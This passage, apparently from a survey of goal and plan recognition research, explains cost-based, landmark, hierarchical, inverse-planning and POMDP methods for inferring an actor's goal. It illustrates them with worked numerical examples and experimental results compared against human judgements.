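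The same reasoning gives a distance from each gate within which that gate must rank first. If the two gates are 300 metres apart, this distance is 200 metres for gate 9. Anyone within it has come more than 300 metres closer to gate 9 than she was at the door, and cannot have come as much closer to gate 5. Staff could work out these distances before any travellers arrive. However, two people standing at the same spot get the same ranking if they came in by the same door, even if one walked straight there and the other spent an hour circling gate 5. The result also requires a fixed map and accurate sightings of position, and a robot in a kitchen usually doesn't have both.

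Vered and Kaminka worked on the same problem in continuous spaces, where a person or robot arm can move through any point instead of between the squares of a grid. They call their approach mirroring, after the way people imagine themselves in another person's position. As Masters and Sardina describe it, the recogniser adds the time taken so far to the time the best continuation to each goal would take, which saves it from planning the whole path again after each observation. It then divides the time for the best path to the goal by this total, instead of subtracting one from the other. Alice's quickest route to the bakery takes 6 minutes, with or without Mill Lane, so the ratio is 1. Her quickest route to the station takes 7 minutes, or 9 through Mill Lane, so the ratio is 0.78. Dividing each ratio by their sum gives the bakery a probability of 56%.

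Under the ratio, a two-minute detour counts more against a goal on a short walk than on a long one. Masters and Sardina cite earlier work in which the ratio matched people's judgements of goals well. It has no β to choose, but it still contains an assumption about how quickly a detour should count against a goal, and nobody can adjust that assumption for an actor who is unusually careful or careless.

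Other researchers use landmarks instead of planning. A landmark is a fact or action that every plan for a goal must include, such as having ground beans if the goal is coffee and there is no instant. Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi built a recogniser in 2017 that extracts each goal's landmarks in advance and compares them with the observations. A later version by Vered and colleagues scores each goal by the proportion of its landmarks that the actor has reached. If coffee has four landmarks and Alice has reached two, it scores 1/2. Counting landmarks is faster than planning, but it leaves out most of what the actor does. *A Survey on Goal Recognition as Planning* (Meneguzzi and Pereira, 2021) describes such methods as focusing on the overlap between the observations and a goal's necessary conditions. Turning into Mill Lane is not necessary for reaching the bakery, so it would not affect a landmark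 recogniser's scores.

### Using more than one plan

Missing observations cause the cost-based methods little trouble, since a plan that fits the observations can contain extra actions. False observations cause more. If the robot's camera mistakes Alice reaching past the juicer for Alice pressing an orange, every plan for coffee that fits the observations must include pressing an orange, which adds unnecessary cost. In 2016 Sohrabi, Riabov and Udrea let a plan leave an observation unexplained in exchange for a penalty. Their method favours goals with low-cost plans that explain most of the observations.

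They also used a top-k planner, which returns the k best plans it can find instead of just one. Masters and Sardina report that averaging over several plans gave more reliable results. It also partly corrects for the shortcut in the earlier formula, since several good plans that fit can now count towards a goal, not just one. Because the recogniser keeps the plans, it can predict the actor's next actions as well as her goal.

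A set of generated plans is in effect a plan library that the recogniser builds, so each plan needs a weight. *Planning as Goal Recognition* works out this weighting for an observer with limited resources who knows only a sample of the possible courses of action. The probability of a goal is then the total weight of the sampled plans that begin with the observed actions and reach the goal, divided by the total weight of all sampled courses of action that begin with the observed actions.

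Suppose Mill Lane ends in a fork. The left branch goes to the bakery, and the right branch leads to a junction with three roads, none of which goes there. An observer who gives all four routes equal weight assigns the bakery a probability of 25%. One who thinks Alice chooses at random at each junction assigns it 50%, because she would go left half the time. If the sample of routes omits the left branch, the bakery's probability is zero, even if it is an obvious destination to someone who knows the town.

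This model was meant to improve planners, not to recognise goals. A planner explores many partial plans, and the paper uses scores of this type to guess which of them are heading towards the goal. Adding such a score to an existing planner raised the number of standard problems it solved from 1,510 to 1,560 out of 1,831. This is evidence that the scores help a search, but it does not show whether people weight their options in either of the two ways. The limited resources are also the observer's, so the model does not estimate how far ahead the actor can think.

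### Planning with a hierarchy of tasks

The recognisers described so far in this section work with flat lists of actions, which leave out a library's division into tasks and subtasks. That division is useful information about how people behave. In 2018 Höller and colleagues restored it by giving the planner a set of tasks and methods for breaking them down. They also included the conditions and effects of each action, so that the planner could check whether the steps were possible. Their recogniser returns a goal whose plan fits the observations, but it doesn't assign that goal a probability.

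Zhang, Ip and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition* that choosing the lowest-cost plan that fits the observations can select the wrong goal. For example, one goal might have plans that cost 3 and 5, while another has a single plan that costs 6. If the observations fit the plans that cost 5 and 6, this method selects the first goal. But an actor with that goal would have passed up the plan that cost 3, while an actor with the second goal would have done what we saw.

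Their own recogniser uses a model of the actor much like the one Goldman and colleagues used with a plan library, except that the actor is more likely to choose lower-cost methods. The recogniser uses the planner to find two plans for each goal, one that fits the observations and one without that restriction, and compares how probable they are under this model. To save time, it does this only for the first few goals for which the planner finds a plan that fits the observations.

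Zhang and colleagues tested their recogniser on simulated cooks preparing meals of up to three courses, with over 1,000 possible menus. After the first 20% of a cook's actions, its best guess was right 10.5% of the time, compared with 6.0% for Höller and colleagues' method. At 40%, the figures were 44.0% and 32.6%. By 80%, Höller and colleagues' method was ahead, with 91.5% against 80.3%. Zhang and colleagues attribute this reversal to the test data. A planner had generated the cooks' behaviour, so the cooks followed the lowest-cost plans, which Höller and colleagues' method assumes and theirs does not. A version of their recogniser that scored plans by cost alone reached 91.3%, which supports this explanation.

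They also tested how the older method handles an irrelevant action. When they added a step in which a cook making spaghetti carbonara put milk in a second pot, the method's explanation was that he was also making vanilla pudding. When the added step was putting spaghetti in a third pot, the method produced no explanation. The new framework can in theory give such actions a small probability, but Zhang and colleagues could not run the same test on it because they had no planner that supports inserting actions from outside the hierarchy.

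### When a planner plays the actor

The reversal in the cooking results raises the question of how far benchmark scores in general depend on the way the test behaviour was produced. Researchers seldom have recordings of people whose goals they know, so they usually generate the behaviour with a planner. A recogniser may then do well because its assumptions match the way the planner selects actions.

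*Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation* tries to measure this by using a top-k planner to generate five different plans for each goal in Ramírez and Geffner's benchmark. It then runs a leading landmark recogniser on partial observations of each plan. In one example with lettered blocks and half of the actions observed, the recogniser identifies the goal from only one of the five plans.

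The evaluation uses three measures. The first is the average number of goals the recogniser accepts, which is 1.47 given 10% of the actions and 1.11 given all of them. The second is accuracy, the share of goals on the list that the recogniser judges correctly, whether it accepts or rejects them. This measure is generous, since a recogniser that accepts only one goal from a list of 20, and the wrong one, still judges 18 correctly and scores 90%. The third is the share of accepted goals that are correct. Accuracy and this third measure were calculated under a range of requirements, from recognising the goal from at least one of the five plans to recognising it from all five.

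| Actions observed | Accuracy, one plan of five | Accuracy, all five | Accepted goals correct, one plan of five | Accepted goals correct, all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 89% | 76% | 57% | 13% |
| 30% | 96% | 85% | 78% | 35% |
| 50% | 98% | 91% | 90% | 54% |
| 100% | 99% | 99% | 95% | 93% |

On the old benchmark, the same recogniser was 85% accurate when given 10% of the actions and 95% accurate when given half of them. On the new one, if it has to succeed with all five plans, its accuracy is 9 points lower with 10% of the actions and 4 points lower with half. The paper attributes the decline to planner bias, but the stricter requirement would lower the score anyway. A recogniser with an independent 80% chance of success on each plan would succeed with all five only 33% of the time, whichever planner had made them. If the recogniser has to succeed with only one of the five plans,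 its accuracy is higher than on the old benchmark.

So the size of the bias remains uncertain. The figures do show that this recogniser's success depends heavily on which of several plans the actor follows, at least when most of her actions are unseen. They cover only one landmark-based recogniser, and the cost-based methods may be more sensitive to the choice of plan, or less.

### Whose costs?

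*What's the Context?* (Masters and Vered, 2021), a survey of the field, identifies 20 assumptions that researchers make, often without mentioning them, when they recognise goals with a model of the environment. The survey found that, unless they state otherwise, researchers assume that the world does not change by itself, that actions are deterministic, and that the actor has one goal and sticks to it. They also assume that the actor shares the recogniser's model of the world, including the costs.

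That last assumption has the widest effects, because it determines what counts as near-optimal behaviour. Recognisers usually apply their own costs to the actor, and Masters and Vered observe that someone who acts well by her own costs can then look irrational. Suppose Alice is pushing a pram. The 7-minute route to the station has a flight of steps, which she dislikes as much as 4 extra minutes of walking. Its cost to her is therefore 11, so the 9-minute route through Mill Lane is better. Δ for the station is now 2, the same as for the bakery, and the recogniser ought to give each of them 50%. If it counts only minutes, it will still give the bakery 88%.

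A designer who found out that Alice minds the steps could include them in the costs, but the method would not reveal this because it takes the costs as an input. Changing β doesn't help either. With equal priors, the recogniser would still rate the bakery as more likely, though by a different margin. Mirroring has the same problem more obviously, because a recogniser that interprets Alice's actions by what it would be doing in her place will go wrong wherever she differs from it.

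Masters and Vered also found that the same term can have different meanings. "Noise" sometimes refers to observations of things that never happened, as when the camera wrongly reports that an orange was pressed, and sometimes to real but wasteful behaviour, as when Alice goes back for her keys. A recogniser built to tolerate one kind may not tolerate the other. Ramírez and Geffner's formula uses β to allow for wasteful behaviour, but it has no separate way to allow for false observations.

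The assumption of equal priors is also ambiguous. The recogniser may start with equal priors and update them after each observation, or it may keep them fixed and reconsider the whole sequence each time. Mixing the two methods counts the same evidence twice. For example, if the recogniser took its 88% for the bakery as a new prior and applied the formula to the turn into Mill Lane again, it would become 98% sure without having seen anything new.

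The list of goals needs the same care. *Domain Independent Goal Recognition* notes that Ramírez and Geffner assume somebody supplies a small set of possible goals, so their method cannot recognise a goal that nobody listed. The usual set-up also does not allow Alice to set out for the bakery and then decide to catch a train. Masters and Vered mention early work on goals that change, but say that few researchers have followed it up.

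Finally, classical planners of the kind Ramírez and Geffner used need a known starting situation and actions whose outcomes are certain, so they cannot model Alice's grinder, which jams one time in ten. The designer can declare that grinding always works, but then making coffee has the same cost whether Alice trusts the grinder or expects it to jam half the time, even though she would choose juice in the second case. Later methods extend the comparison of goals to uncertain actions and to actors who cannot see the whole situation, and some learn from recorded behaviour instead of relying on a hand-written model. For uncertain actions, the recogniser has to replace the cost of a fixed plan with the expected value of a policy.

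## Inverse planning in Markov decision processes

Inverse planning infers what an actor wants by applying Bayes' rule to a model of how she plans, usually a Markov decision process. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe explained the name in *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (2005) by comparing it with vision. Graphics software calculates an image from a description of a scene, and a person looking at the image works back to the scene. Similarly, planning leads from a goal to actions, and an observer works back from the actions to the goal. Like Schmidt and colleagues with BELIEVER, they wanted to know how people infer goals from actions.

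One result they hoped to explain came from experiments with infants by Gergely, Csibra and colleagues. The infants repeatedly watched a coloured circle jump over an obstacle to reach another object. The experimenters then moved the obstacle out of the way. The infants looked longer when the circle still took its curved path than when it went straight, which suggests that the curved path surprised them. Other infants, who had seen the same jumps without an obstacle in the way, looked equally long at both. An observer who had only memorised the circle's route would have expected the curve. Expecting the straight path requires knowing the circle's goal and working out the best way to reach it in the new surroundings.

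### From Q-values to a probability for each goal

*Goal Inference as Inverse Planning* (Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, 2007) sets out the calculation in detail. The recogniser first describes the actor's surroundings as an MDP in which every action has a negative reward until she reaches her goal. It then solves the MDP separately for each candidate goal, which gives a Q-value for every action in every state. The method can handle Alice's unreliable grinder because a Q-value averages over the times it works and jams.

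The Boltzmann choice rule turns these Q-values into probabilities. For an actor with goal G in state s,

P(a|s,G) = exp(β × Q_G(s,a)) / Σ exp(β × Q_G(s,b)), summed over all the actions b available in s

The actor's choice probabilities depend only on the differences between Q-values. If one action's Q-value is higher than another's by d, the actor is exp(βd) times as likely to take the better one. Mistakes that lose a lot of value are therefore much rarer than those that lose little, but when β is 0 she chooses uniformly at random.

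The likelihood of a whole path is the product of the probabilities of its steps, and Bayes' rule combines this with the prior:

P(G|O) ∝ P(G) × P(a₁|s₁,G) × P(a₂|s₂,G) × … × P(aₙ|sₙ,G)

The transition probabilities do not appear because they are the same for every goal. They are needed if the recogniser observes states but not actions. If Alice is at the counter and the beans are still whole, she may have waited, or tried the grinder and had it jam. The recogniser must then add up the probabilities of all the actions that could have led to what it observes.

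Suppose Alice is standing in an office corridor. The kitchen is three cells to her right and the printer three cells to her left. She can step left or right, each step costs 1, and the two goals are equally likely. If she wants the kitchen, a step to the right leaves two more, so its Q-value is −3. A step to the left leaves four more, so its Q-value is −5. With β at 1, the probability that she steps right is

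exp(−3) / (exp(−3) + exp(−5)) = 0.88

If she wants the printer, the same step has a probability of 0.12. After one step to the right, the probability that she wants the kitchen is 88%. A second step to the right multiplies the likelihoods by 0.88 and 0.12 again, which raises that probability to 98%. If β is 0.5, the two likelihoods for each step are 0.73 and 0.27, and it takes two steps to reach 88%. A recogniser that assumes a more careless actor needs to observe more steps to reach the same probability.

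These figures use Q-values for an actor who makes no mistakes after the present step. Baker and colleagues' 2005 model instead uses the expected cost for an actor who keeps choosing by the Boltzmann rule and so can make further mistakes. A step in the wrong direction then adds more than two steps on average, because she may take other wrong steps while recovering. In a very long corridor with β at 1, this raises the probability of a step towards the goal from 0.88 to about 0.92.

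The recogniser can also predict what the actor will do next. It works out the probability of the future actions A′ under each goal and weights these by how probable the goals now are:

P(A′|O) = Σ P(A′|G) × P(G|O), summed over the candidate goals

After Alice's first step to the right, the probability that her second is also to the right is 0.88 × 0.88 + 0.12 × 0.12, or 79%. The same formula works in surroundings she has not yet entered. If a locked door blocks the corridor tomorrow and she still wants the same thing, the recogniser solves the MDP for the new layout and uses the new action probabilities in the formula. The 2005 model reproduced the infants' expectation of a straight path in this way.

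Unlike the cost-difference method, this calculation needs the value of every action at every point on the path, which takes enough computation to matter in larger problems.

### Changes of mind and errands on the way

A fixed goal explains some behaviour poorly. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, begin with a woman walking down a street who pauses, turns round and runs the other way. She may be behaving erratically, she may have changed her mind, or she may have dropped off a letter and be hurrying to her next errand. Baker and colleagues built a model for each possibility.

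In M1, the actor keeps the same goal until she reaches it. Any detour has to be a mistake, so the model can fit the woman's turn only with a low β.

In M2, the actor may switch to another goal after any action, with a fixed probability. To allow for this, the recogniser shifts some of each goal's probability to the other goals at each step, then applies Bayes' rule to the new action. This makes old evidence count for less than recent evidence.

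In M3, the actor has a constant final goal but may first visit a subgoal anywhere in the environment. A subgoal can explain almost any detour, so the prior has to keep the recogniser from inferring one too readily. If each of the 150 squares in a maze is equally likely to be the subgoal, each has a prior probability below 1%. A small deviation is then more likely to be a mistake, while a large detour, or the same detour made several times, is better evidence of a subgoal.

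The fourth model, H, is a simple heuristic that uses only the last move and favours whatever goal the actor has just moved towards. Baker and colleagues treat it as the extreme case of M2, in which the actor's goal can change arbitrarily after every action. (The 2007 paper uses the labels M2 and M3 the other way round.)

The corridor shows how M1, M2 and H differ. Suppose Alice takes two steps towards the kitchen and then one back. With β at 1 and a 25% chance of a switch after each step, the models give the kitchen these probabilities:

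| Alice's steps so far | M1 | M2 | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| Right, right | 98% | 94% | 88% |
| Right, right, left | 88% | 26% | 12% |

Under M1, the step back cancels one of the steps forward, and Alice is still probably on her way to the kitchen. Under M2, she has probably changed her mind. Under H, the probability that she is going to the printer is 88%, whatever she did earlier. Under M3, she could have taken the same three steps because she had something to collect two cells to the right before going to the printer.

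### How well the models match people's judgements

Baker and colleagues compared all four models with the judgements of people watching animated mazes. In the first experiment, 16 participants saw a dot, described as a member of an intelligent alien species, moving across a grid 17 squares wide and nine high. The letters A, B and C marked three possible goals. A wall extended up from the bottom edge of the maze, either solid or with a gap that the dot could go through. In each of the 99 stimuli, the animation paused before the dot reached a goal, and participants rated how likely each goal was.

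In the second experiment, 16 participants saw the same paths, but each saw a whole path before judging which goal the alien "had in mind" at an earlier point on it. In the third, 23 participants watched a dot travel to a single visible goal up to four times from different starting points. In some conditions the dot always passed through the same unmarked square. Participants then judged whether the dot would take a direct route from a new starting point or go through that square again.

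The table gives the correlation between each model's output and the participants' average ratings. Baker and colleagues tested the models on data not used to fit them, so that a model would not score well merely because it had more adjustable parameters.

| What participants judged | M1 | M2 | M3 | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The goal now | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| The goal at an earlier point | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
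| The route from a new starting point | −0.03 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.54 |

Although H uses only the last move, its correlation in the first experiment is within 0.01 of the best model's. All four models produced similar results for most of the stimuli, because when a dot goes straight to a goal, its last move and its history suggest the same goal. The overall correlation mostly reflects these easy cases.

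The models differ in the cases with a gap in the wall, at the dot's tenth and eleventh steps. In one of these cases, the dot goes around the wall although the gap would have been a shortcut to B. By the tenth step it has passed the wall, and its last move fits A and B equally well, so H rated them about equally likely. Participants rated A nearly twice as likely as B, presumably because a dot heading for B would have used the gap. The three models that use the whole path also favoured A.

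If the eleventh step then went clearly towards B, participants switched to B at once. M2 and H did too, M3 switched only weakly, and M1 still favoured A because of all the earlier evidence. Only M2 matched people both times. These few trials included all of H's largest errors in the first experiment, so they are much better evidence than the difference between 0.97 and 0.96 that people use the whole path.

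M1 and M3 do badly in the second experiment because both assume a constant final goal. Given the full path, each model produces the same answer for every point along it. Participants' answers changed from point to point, and in the end approached the goal that the last part of the path suggested.

M2 fails in the third experiment for the opposite reason. If the dot repeatedly detours to a square, M2 attributes each detour to a change of goal and predicts more changes, in no particular direction. M3 infers that visiting the square is one of the dot's goals and predicts that it will also go there from the new starting point. An earlier experiment in the 2005 paper found the same pattern with a mouse that reached some cheese by way of a particular spot. The 16 observers at first expected the mouse to take the direct route from a new starting point, but became more confident that it would visit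 the spot each time they saw it do so. The right explanation of a detour therefore depends on what else the observer has seen, and a model that identifies the current goal well may predict the next journey badly.

### What the fitted numbers describe

To get these results, Baker and colleagues chose the values of β and the other parameters that gave the best match with participants' ratings. The fitted values describe the actor that observers had in mind, so β does not measure how reliably the dots took the better action. There was no real actor to compare with the imagined one, because the researchers constructed each path by choosing a destination and deciding whether the dot would go around the wall or through it.

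The first two experiments used the same paths, but M2 matched the ratings best with β at 2.0 and a 25% chance of switching goals in the first, and with β at 0.5 and a 65% chance in the second. Since the paths were the same, the change in these values reflects how the observers judged the dots, not how the dots moved. Baker and colleagues suggest two reasons for the lower β. The second group had read that scientists were not sure how the aliens decided where to go, and judging a goal in hindsight may also be harder.

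β also depends on what else the model allows. In the first experiment, M1 fitted best with β at 0.5, while M3 and H fitted best at 2.5. M1 has no changes of mind or errands, so it has to treat a dot that turns aside as making mistakes. The same ratings thus suggest a careless actor under one model and a fairly careful one under another.

The models also used information that participants were not given, including the cost of each move and the rule that every action has its intended effect. The researchers assumed people would take both for granted. There was no discounting, and the dot always knew the whole maze. Baker and colleagues say future work should test these assumptions about how people understand action. They also leave open how closely people's intuitive model of behaviour resembles the processes that actually produce it, and compare this model with intuitive physics, where people's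 ideas about moving objects are sometimes simpler than the truth.

To find out more, they suggest recording how observers plan in the same mazes, then checking whether a model of that planning predicts how the observers interpret others. This would give two sets of parameters, one from what a person does and one from what she expects others to do. If Alice hardly ever takes a wrong turn but assumes that her colleagues often do, her own walks would give a high β and her ratings a low one.

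Some later work sets β in advance instead of fitting it to human behaviour. *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning* (2026) uses inverse planning to infer other agents' goals and beliefs, with β set to 0.5 in all four of its experiments. This prevents the model from gaining accuracy by tuning β to the data it has to explain, but 0.5 is then an assumption about the actor.

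### Actors who plan only a little way ahead

Solving an MDP for every goal is quick in a maze of 153 squares, but not in a problem with lettered blocks, which can have about 100,000 states, or in an attack on a group of servers, which can have about 10³⁰. This method also seems an odd theory of how people understand one another, because the observer must work out the best action in situations that the actor may never reach.

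*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) deals with both difficulties by assuming that the actor doesn't work everything out either. The actor searches for a plan, but draws a random limit on how many states she will explore. The search is also noisy, so she usually but not always explores the most promising state next. When she reaches the limit, she follows the partial plan she has, and she searches again when it runs out or something unexpected happens. Unlike a Boltzmann actor, who makes mistakes when choosing actions, she makes them when planning and then does what she planned.

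The recogniser's algorithm, Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS), keeps a collection of hypotheses, each consisting of a goal and a partial plan for reaching it. After each of the actor's actions, the recogniser extends only the plans that are too short to cover it. It then gives more weight to the hypotheses that predicted what happened, and when a few of them hold most of the weight, it can replace the unlikely ones with copies of the likely ones. It can also bring back a discarded goal, or revise a plan from about the point where it stopped fitting the actor's behaviour. The amount of planning therefore grows with the length of the path, and the recogniser never has to solve the whole problem for each goal.

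This model can account for plans that fail. In one of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' mazes, an actor wants a blue gem behind two locked doors, and each key works only once. The actor opens the first door with the only key it has picked up, not realising that it needed to collect two others first, and can then no longer reach the gem. People often make their own goals impossible in this way. Alice may want milk in her coffee but pour the last of it over her cereal. Ramírez and Geffner's cost-based method compares plans that achieve a goal, so it cannot recognise a goal that the actor's own actions have made impossible. SIPS can still favour the blue gem because an actor planning only a little way ahead would have used the key on that door.

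In a pilot study, eight people judged an actor's goal in ten of these mazes, six of which showed inefficient or failed plans. Their average judgements correlated at 0.89 with SIPS and at 0.51 with a version of Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning that used the Boltzmann rule. In one maze, the actor turned back to fetch a second key. The Boltzmann version still assigned a high probability to the wrong gem because it treated turning back as a series of fairly ordinary slips. Eight people and ten mazes are too few to estimate how large the difference would be elsewhere.

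Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also measured how often each method ranked the true goal first after a quarter and after three quarters of the actor's path. The last column shows results for a Boltzmann recogniser with an unfair advantage: it was given all the test paths in advance, so it could concentrate its calculations on the relevant states.

| Problem | SIPS | Boltzmann | Boltzmann, paths known in advance |
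|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi collecting a passenger, 3 goals | 53%, then 67% | 33%, then 92% | 42%, then 86% |
| Doors, keys and gems, 3 goals | 74%, then 74% | 33%, then 33% | 44%, then 80% |
| Words from lettered blocks, 5 goals | 78%, then 91% | 42%, then 56% | 73%, then 96% |
| Attack on servers, 20 goals | 65%, then 87% | 5%, then 5% | 94%, then 100% |

In the gem and server problems, the ordinary Boltzmann recogniser did no better than guessing because it could not finish solving the MDP. It was also much slower than SIPS, averaging 154 seconds per step in the gem problem, where SIPS took less than one. These results are evidence that the calculation was too large, not that the Boltzmann rule describes actors badly. In the taxi problem, which has only 125 states, the ordinary Boltzmann recogniser was clearly better than SIPS by the later point. The version with advance knowledge was ahead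 of SIPS at that point in all four problems.

The test paths also suited SIPS, because some were optimal and the rest came from the same model of limited planning that SIPS assumes, with the same settings. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore tested it on other actors, including five people who each produced 30 paths. Three quarters of the way through, SIPS ranked the true goal first for 79% of the human paths in the gem problem and 73% in the word problem. On paths from its own model, the figures were 73% and 87%. Unlike the experiments with dots, this test used real actors, and SIPS did reasonably well. The settings for persistence and search noise were still assumed, and recognising these people's goals did not reveal how far ahead any of them planned.

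All these tests used a short list of goals. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024) describes a recogniser that instead proposes goals as it goes along, using knowledge of what usually goes together, and then checks them by inverse planning. In a game where a player spells a word by stacking blocks, an I on top of N and K suggests "pink". If the player then puts T on top of P, "pink" is still a natural way to complete the letters, but someone spelling it would be very unlikely to cover the P, so the recogniser drops it. The recogniser again assumes that the player follows the Boltzmann rule, but with Q-values that the player estimates by a limited search.

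A hundred participants played this guessing game, each seeing eight of 16 scenarios. The answer could be any English word of three to eight letters that the blocks allowed, which left between 145 and 807 possibilities. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues measured how much the distribution of people's guesses overlapped with each model's output, on a scale where 1 means the two are identical. The new method scored 0.33 to 0.36, depending on how many hypotheses it kept. Exact inference over every possible word scored 0.31, and proposing words without checking them scored 0.30 to 0.32.

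These differences are small, and the researchers had chosen β and the search limit to increase the overlap. The mistakes are more informative. In one scenario, the first moves misleadingly suggested "atom" and "custom", and both the participants and the new method kept favouring these words for too long. The overlap was also greatest when the method kept only two hypotheses at a time, so people may check their guesses against a model of planning while considering only a few at a time.

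*Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) extends the list of goals to short computer programs, which a robot infers from a few demonstrations. A program can express which subgoals somebody is pursuing and in what order. *More Than Irrational* (2025) comes closer to measuring the actor, because it treats the limit on her memory as an unknown number. The recogniser infers this number from her actions while also keeping track of what she might remember. It still needs a model of how memory fades, since the data only determine a number within that model.

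### Is inverse planning a kind of plan recognition?

Baker and colleagues presented their work as different from plan recognition. In 2005 they criticised the field's probabilistic methods for representing plans as policies, which fail if the environment changes unexpectedly and take a lot of data to learn. In 2009 they said the difference was in how each method obtains the likelihood, which is the probability of each action given each goal. Charniak and Goldman's belief networks and Bui and colleagues' hierarchy of policies need these probabilities in advance, other methods estimate them from a large set of observations, and inverse planning calculates them from costs and a map.

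Ramírez and Geffner's *Goal Recognition over POMDPs* (2011) divides plan recognition into methods that use a library of plans or policies and methods that use a model of the available actions. It puts Baker and colleagues' work in the second group, alongside Ramírez and Geffner's own. Both start with a list of goals and a prior, use a planner to work out how an actor would pursue each goal, and end with a probability for each. On this account, the main difference is that Baker and colleagues use an MDP planner instead of a classical one.

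Baker and colleagues were right about the methods they named, which fail in cases like the closure of exit 12. But they first drew the contrast in 2005, before Ramírez and Geffner replaced the library with a planner. After that change, a calculated likelihood no longer distinguished inverse planning from plan recognition. In 2009, Baker and colleagues noted that earlier work, including Kautz and Allen's, had already used some form of the assumption that actors are rational. They said these earlier models had not been compared with human judgements.

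Ramírez and Geffner describe the inputs and outputs correctly. Judged by their output, M1 and M2 do goal recognition, since they return a probability for each goal and no structured plan. M3 comes a little closer to plan recognition because it can infer a stop on the way, and SIPS comes closer still because every hypothesis includes a partial plan. But Ramírez and Geffner's grouping leaves out the purpose of Baker and colleagues' method, which was to model an observer. A good model of an observer should make the observer's mistakes, such as holding on to "atom" for too long, whereas a good goal recogniser should find the actor's real goal.

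The more recent *Rational Inverse Reasoning* describes plan recognition as inference that assumes optimal planning, and inverse planning as inference that allows the planner to be only boundedly rational. Its description of plan recognition fits the 2009 method that accepted only optimal plans, but not its successor a year later, in which β allows for wasteful behaviour. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) instead compares inverse planning with inverse reinforcement learning, and uses "inverse planning" to mean inferring hidden features of an actor's thinking other than her rewards, such as attentional biases. This aim is much broader than naming one of three letters in a maze, and a method can achieve it only if it treats these features as unknown.

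Ramírez and Geffner also identified two restrictions in Baker and colleagues' method. The recogniser has to observe every action and the state of the world at each step. The actor observes the state too, so the method cannot model Alice searching the wrong cupboard for the beans. To model that, the recogniser has to represent her beliefs.

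## Agents that act on incomplete information

Suppose the coffee beans are in the right-hand cupboard and Alice opens the left-hand one, which is empty. If a recogniser assumes she can see where everything is, it has to treat this as a slip, because opening an empty cupboard brings her no closer to any drink. But if she thought the beans were probably in there, opening it was the best thing she could have done. Once she has looked, her belief changes, and so does her best next action.

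A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, models an actor who has incomplete information. It adds an initial belief and a sensor model to the states, actions, transition probabilities and costs of an ordinary MDP. The initial belief gives the probability of each state the actor might start in. The sensor model gives the probability of each observation she might make, given the state and the action she has just taken.

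### Updating a belief

After each action, the actor updates her belief in two steps. She works out how the action has probably changed the state, then gives more weight to the states in which she would have been likely to observe what she did. If b is her belief before action a, and o is what she observes afterwards, her new belief is

b′(s′) ∝ P(o|s′,a) × Σ P(s′|s,a) b(s), summed over the states s she might have been in before

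In an example from Ramírez and Geffner, a man is looking in three drawers for item A, item B or both. He thinks A is in drawer 1 with probability 0.6 and in drawer 2 with probability 0.4. For B, his probabilities are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 for drawers 1, 2 and 3. When he looks in an open drawer, he has a 20% chance of overlooking an item that is there, but he never sees one that is not there.

Suppose he wants A, looks in drawer 1 and sees nothing. Looking does not move the item, so only the second step matters. The weight for drawer 1 is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, and the weight for drawer 2 is still 0.4. Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 23% and 77%, so he should try drawer 2. If he sees nothing there either, its weight falls to 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08, and the probabilities return to their starting values of 60% and 40%, so he should try drawer 1 again.

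The actor cannot see the state but knows his own belief about it, so a planner can treat the belief as the state. The Q-value of an action is then the average value of the beliefs it might lead to, minus the action's expected cost. Looking in a drawer can therefore have value even though it doesn't change what is in the drawer. Because there are infinitely many possible beliefs, planners usually approximate. Ramírez and Geffner used a planner that concentrates on the beliefs that come up when it simulates the actor.

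### Recognising a goal by simulation

In the simplest version of their method, the recogniser sees every action the actor takes and everything the actor observes. It can therefore track the actor's belief exactly and multiply the probabilities of the actor's choices, as inverse planning does in an MDP. The main version requires neither kind of information.

It begins by solving the POMDP separately for each candidate goal. The Boltzmann choice rule turns the resulting costs into action probabilities, and the recogniser uses these to simulate an actor with that goal. The simulated actor starts from the initial belief, draws an action, draws an observation, updates his belief and continues until he reaches the goal. The recogniser runs m simulations for each goal and counts how many contain the observed actions in the right order, possibly with others in between. If that number is m_O, then

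P(O|G) ≈ m_O / m

For example, if 2,000 of 10,000 simulated searches for A contain the observed actions, the estimated likelihood is 0.2. The estimate is poor for rare behaviour. If someone with a given goal would produce the observed actions only once in 100,000 searches, 10,000 simulations will usually contain no match, and the recogniser will rule the goal out.

In the drawers example, the recogniser observes open(1), open(2), open(1). The prior probabilities are 0.4 for wanting A, 0.4 for wanting B and 0.2 for wanting both. Ramírez and Geffner report posteriors of 0.53, 0.31 and 0.16. Someone who wants A would naturally start with drawer 1 and return to it after two failed searches. Someone who wants B has more reason to start with drawer 2, and if he saw nothing there, the probability that B is in drawer 3 would rise to 58%.

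The evidence is weaker than this account suggests. Dividing each posterior by its prior shows that the observed actions were only about 1.7 times as likely for someone who wanted A as for someone who wanted B. The recogniser may have missed some actions, so a man looking for B could already have searched drawers 2 and 3. The choice rule also lets him open drawer 1 first by mistake. The actions were about as likely for someone who wanted both items as for someone who wanted only B, and the posterior for wanting both is half as large because its prior was half as large.

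Ramírez and Geffner tested the method on this problem and two others. In one, an office worker wants to print an article, have coffee or do both, and the printer may be clogged or out of paper. In the other, a cook makes one of five dishes with ingredients placed at random in two cupboards. The table gives results for 10,000 simulations per goal, with β set to 40.

| Problem | States | Goals | Time to solve for all goals | Time to process one set of observations | True goal ranked first, given 30%, 50% and 70% of actions |
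|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 2,304 | 3 | 3.4 s | 25 s | 100%, 100%, 100% |
| Drawers | 3,072 | 3 | 4.5 s | 39 s | 77%, 80%, 93% |
| Kitchen | 69,120 | 5 | 10.1 s | 95 s | 73%, 85%, 95% |

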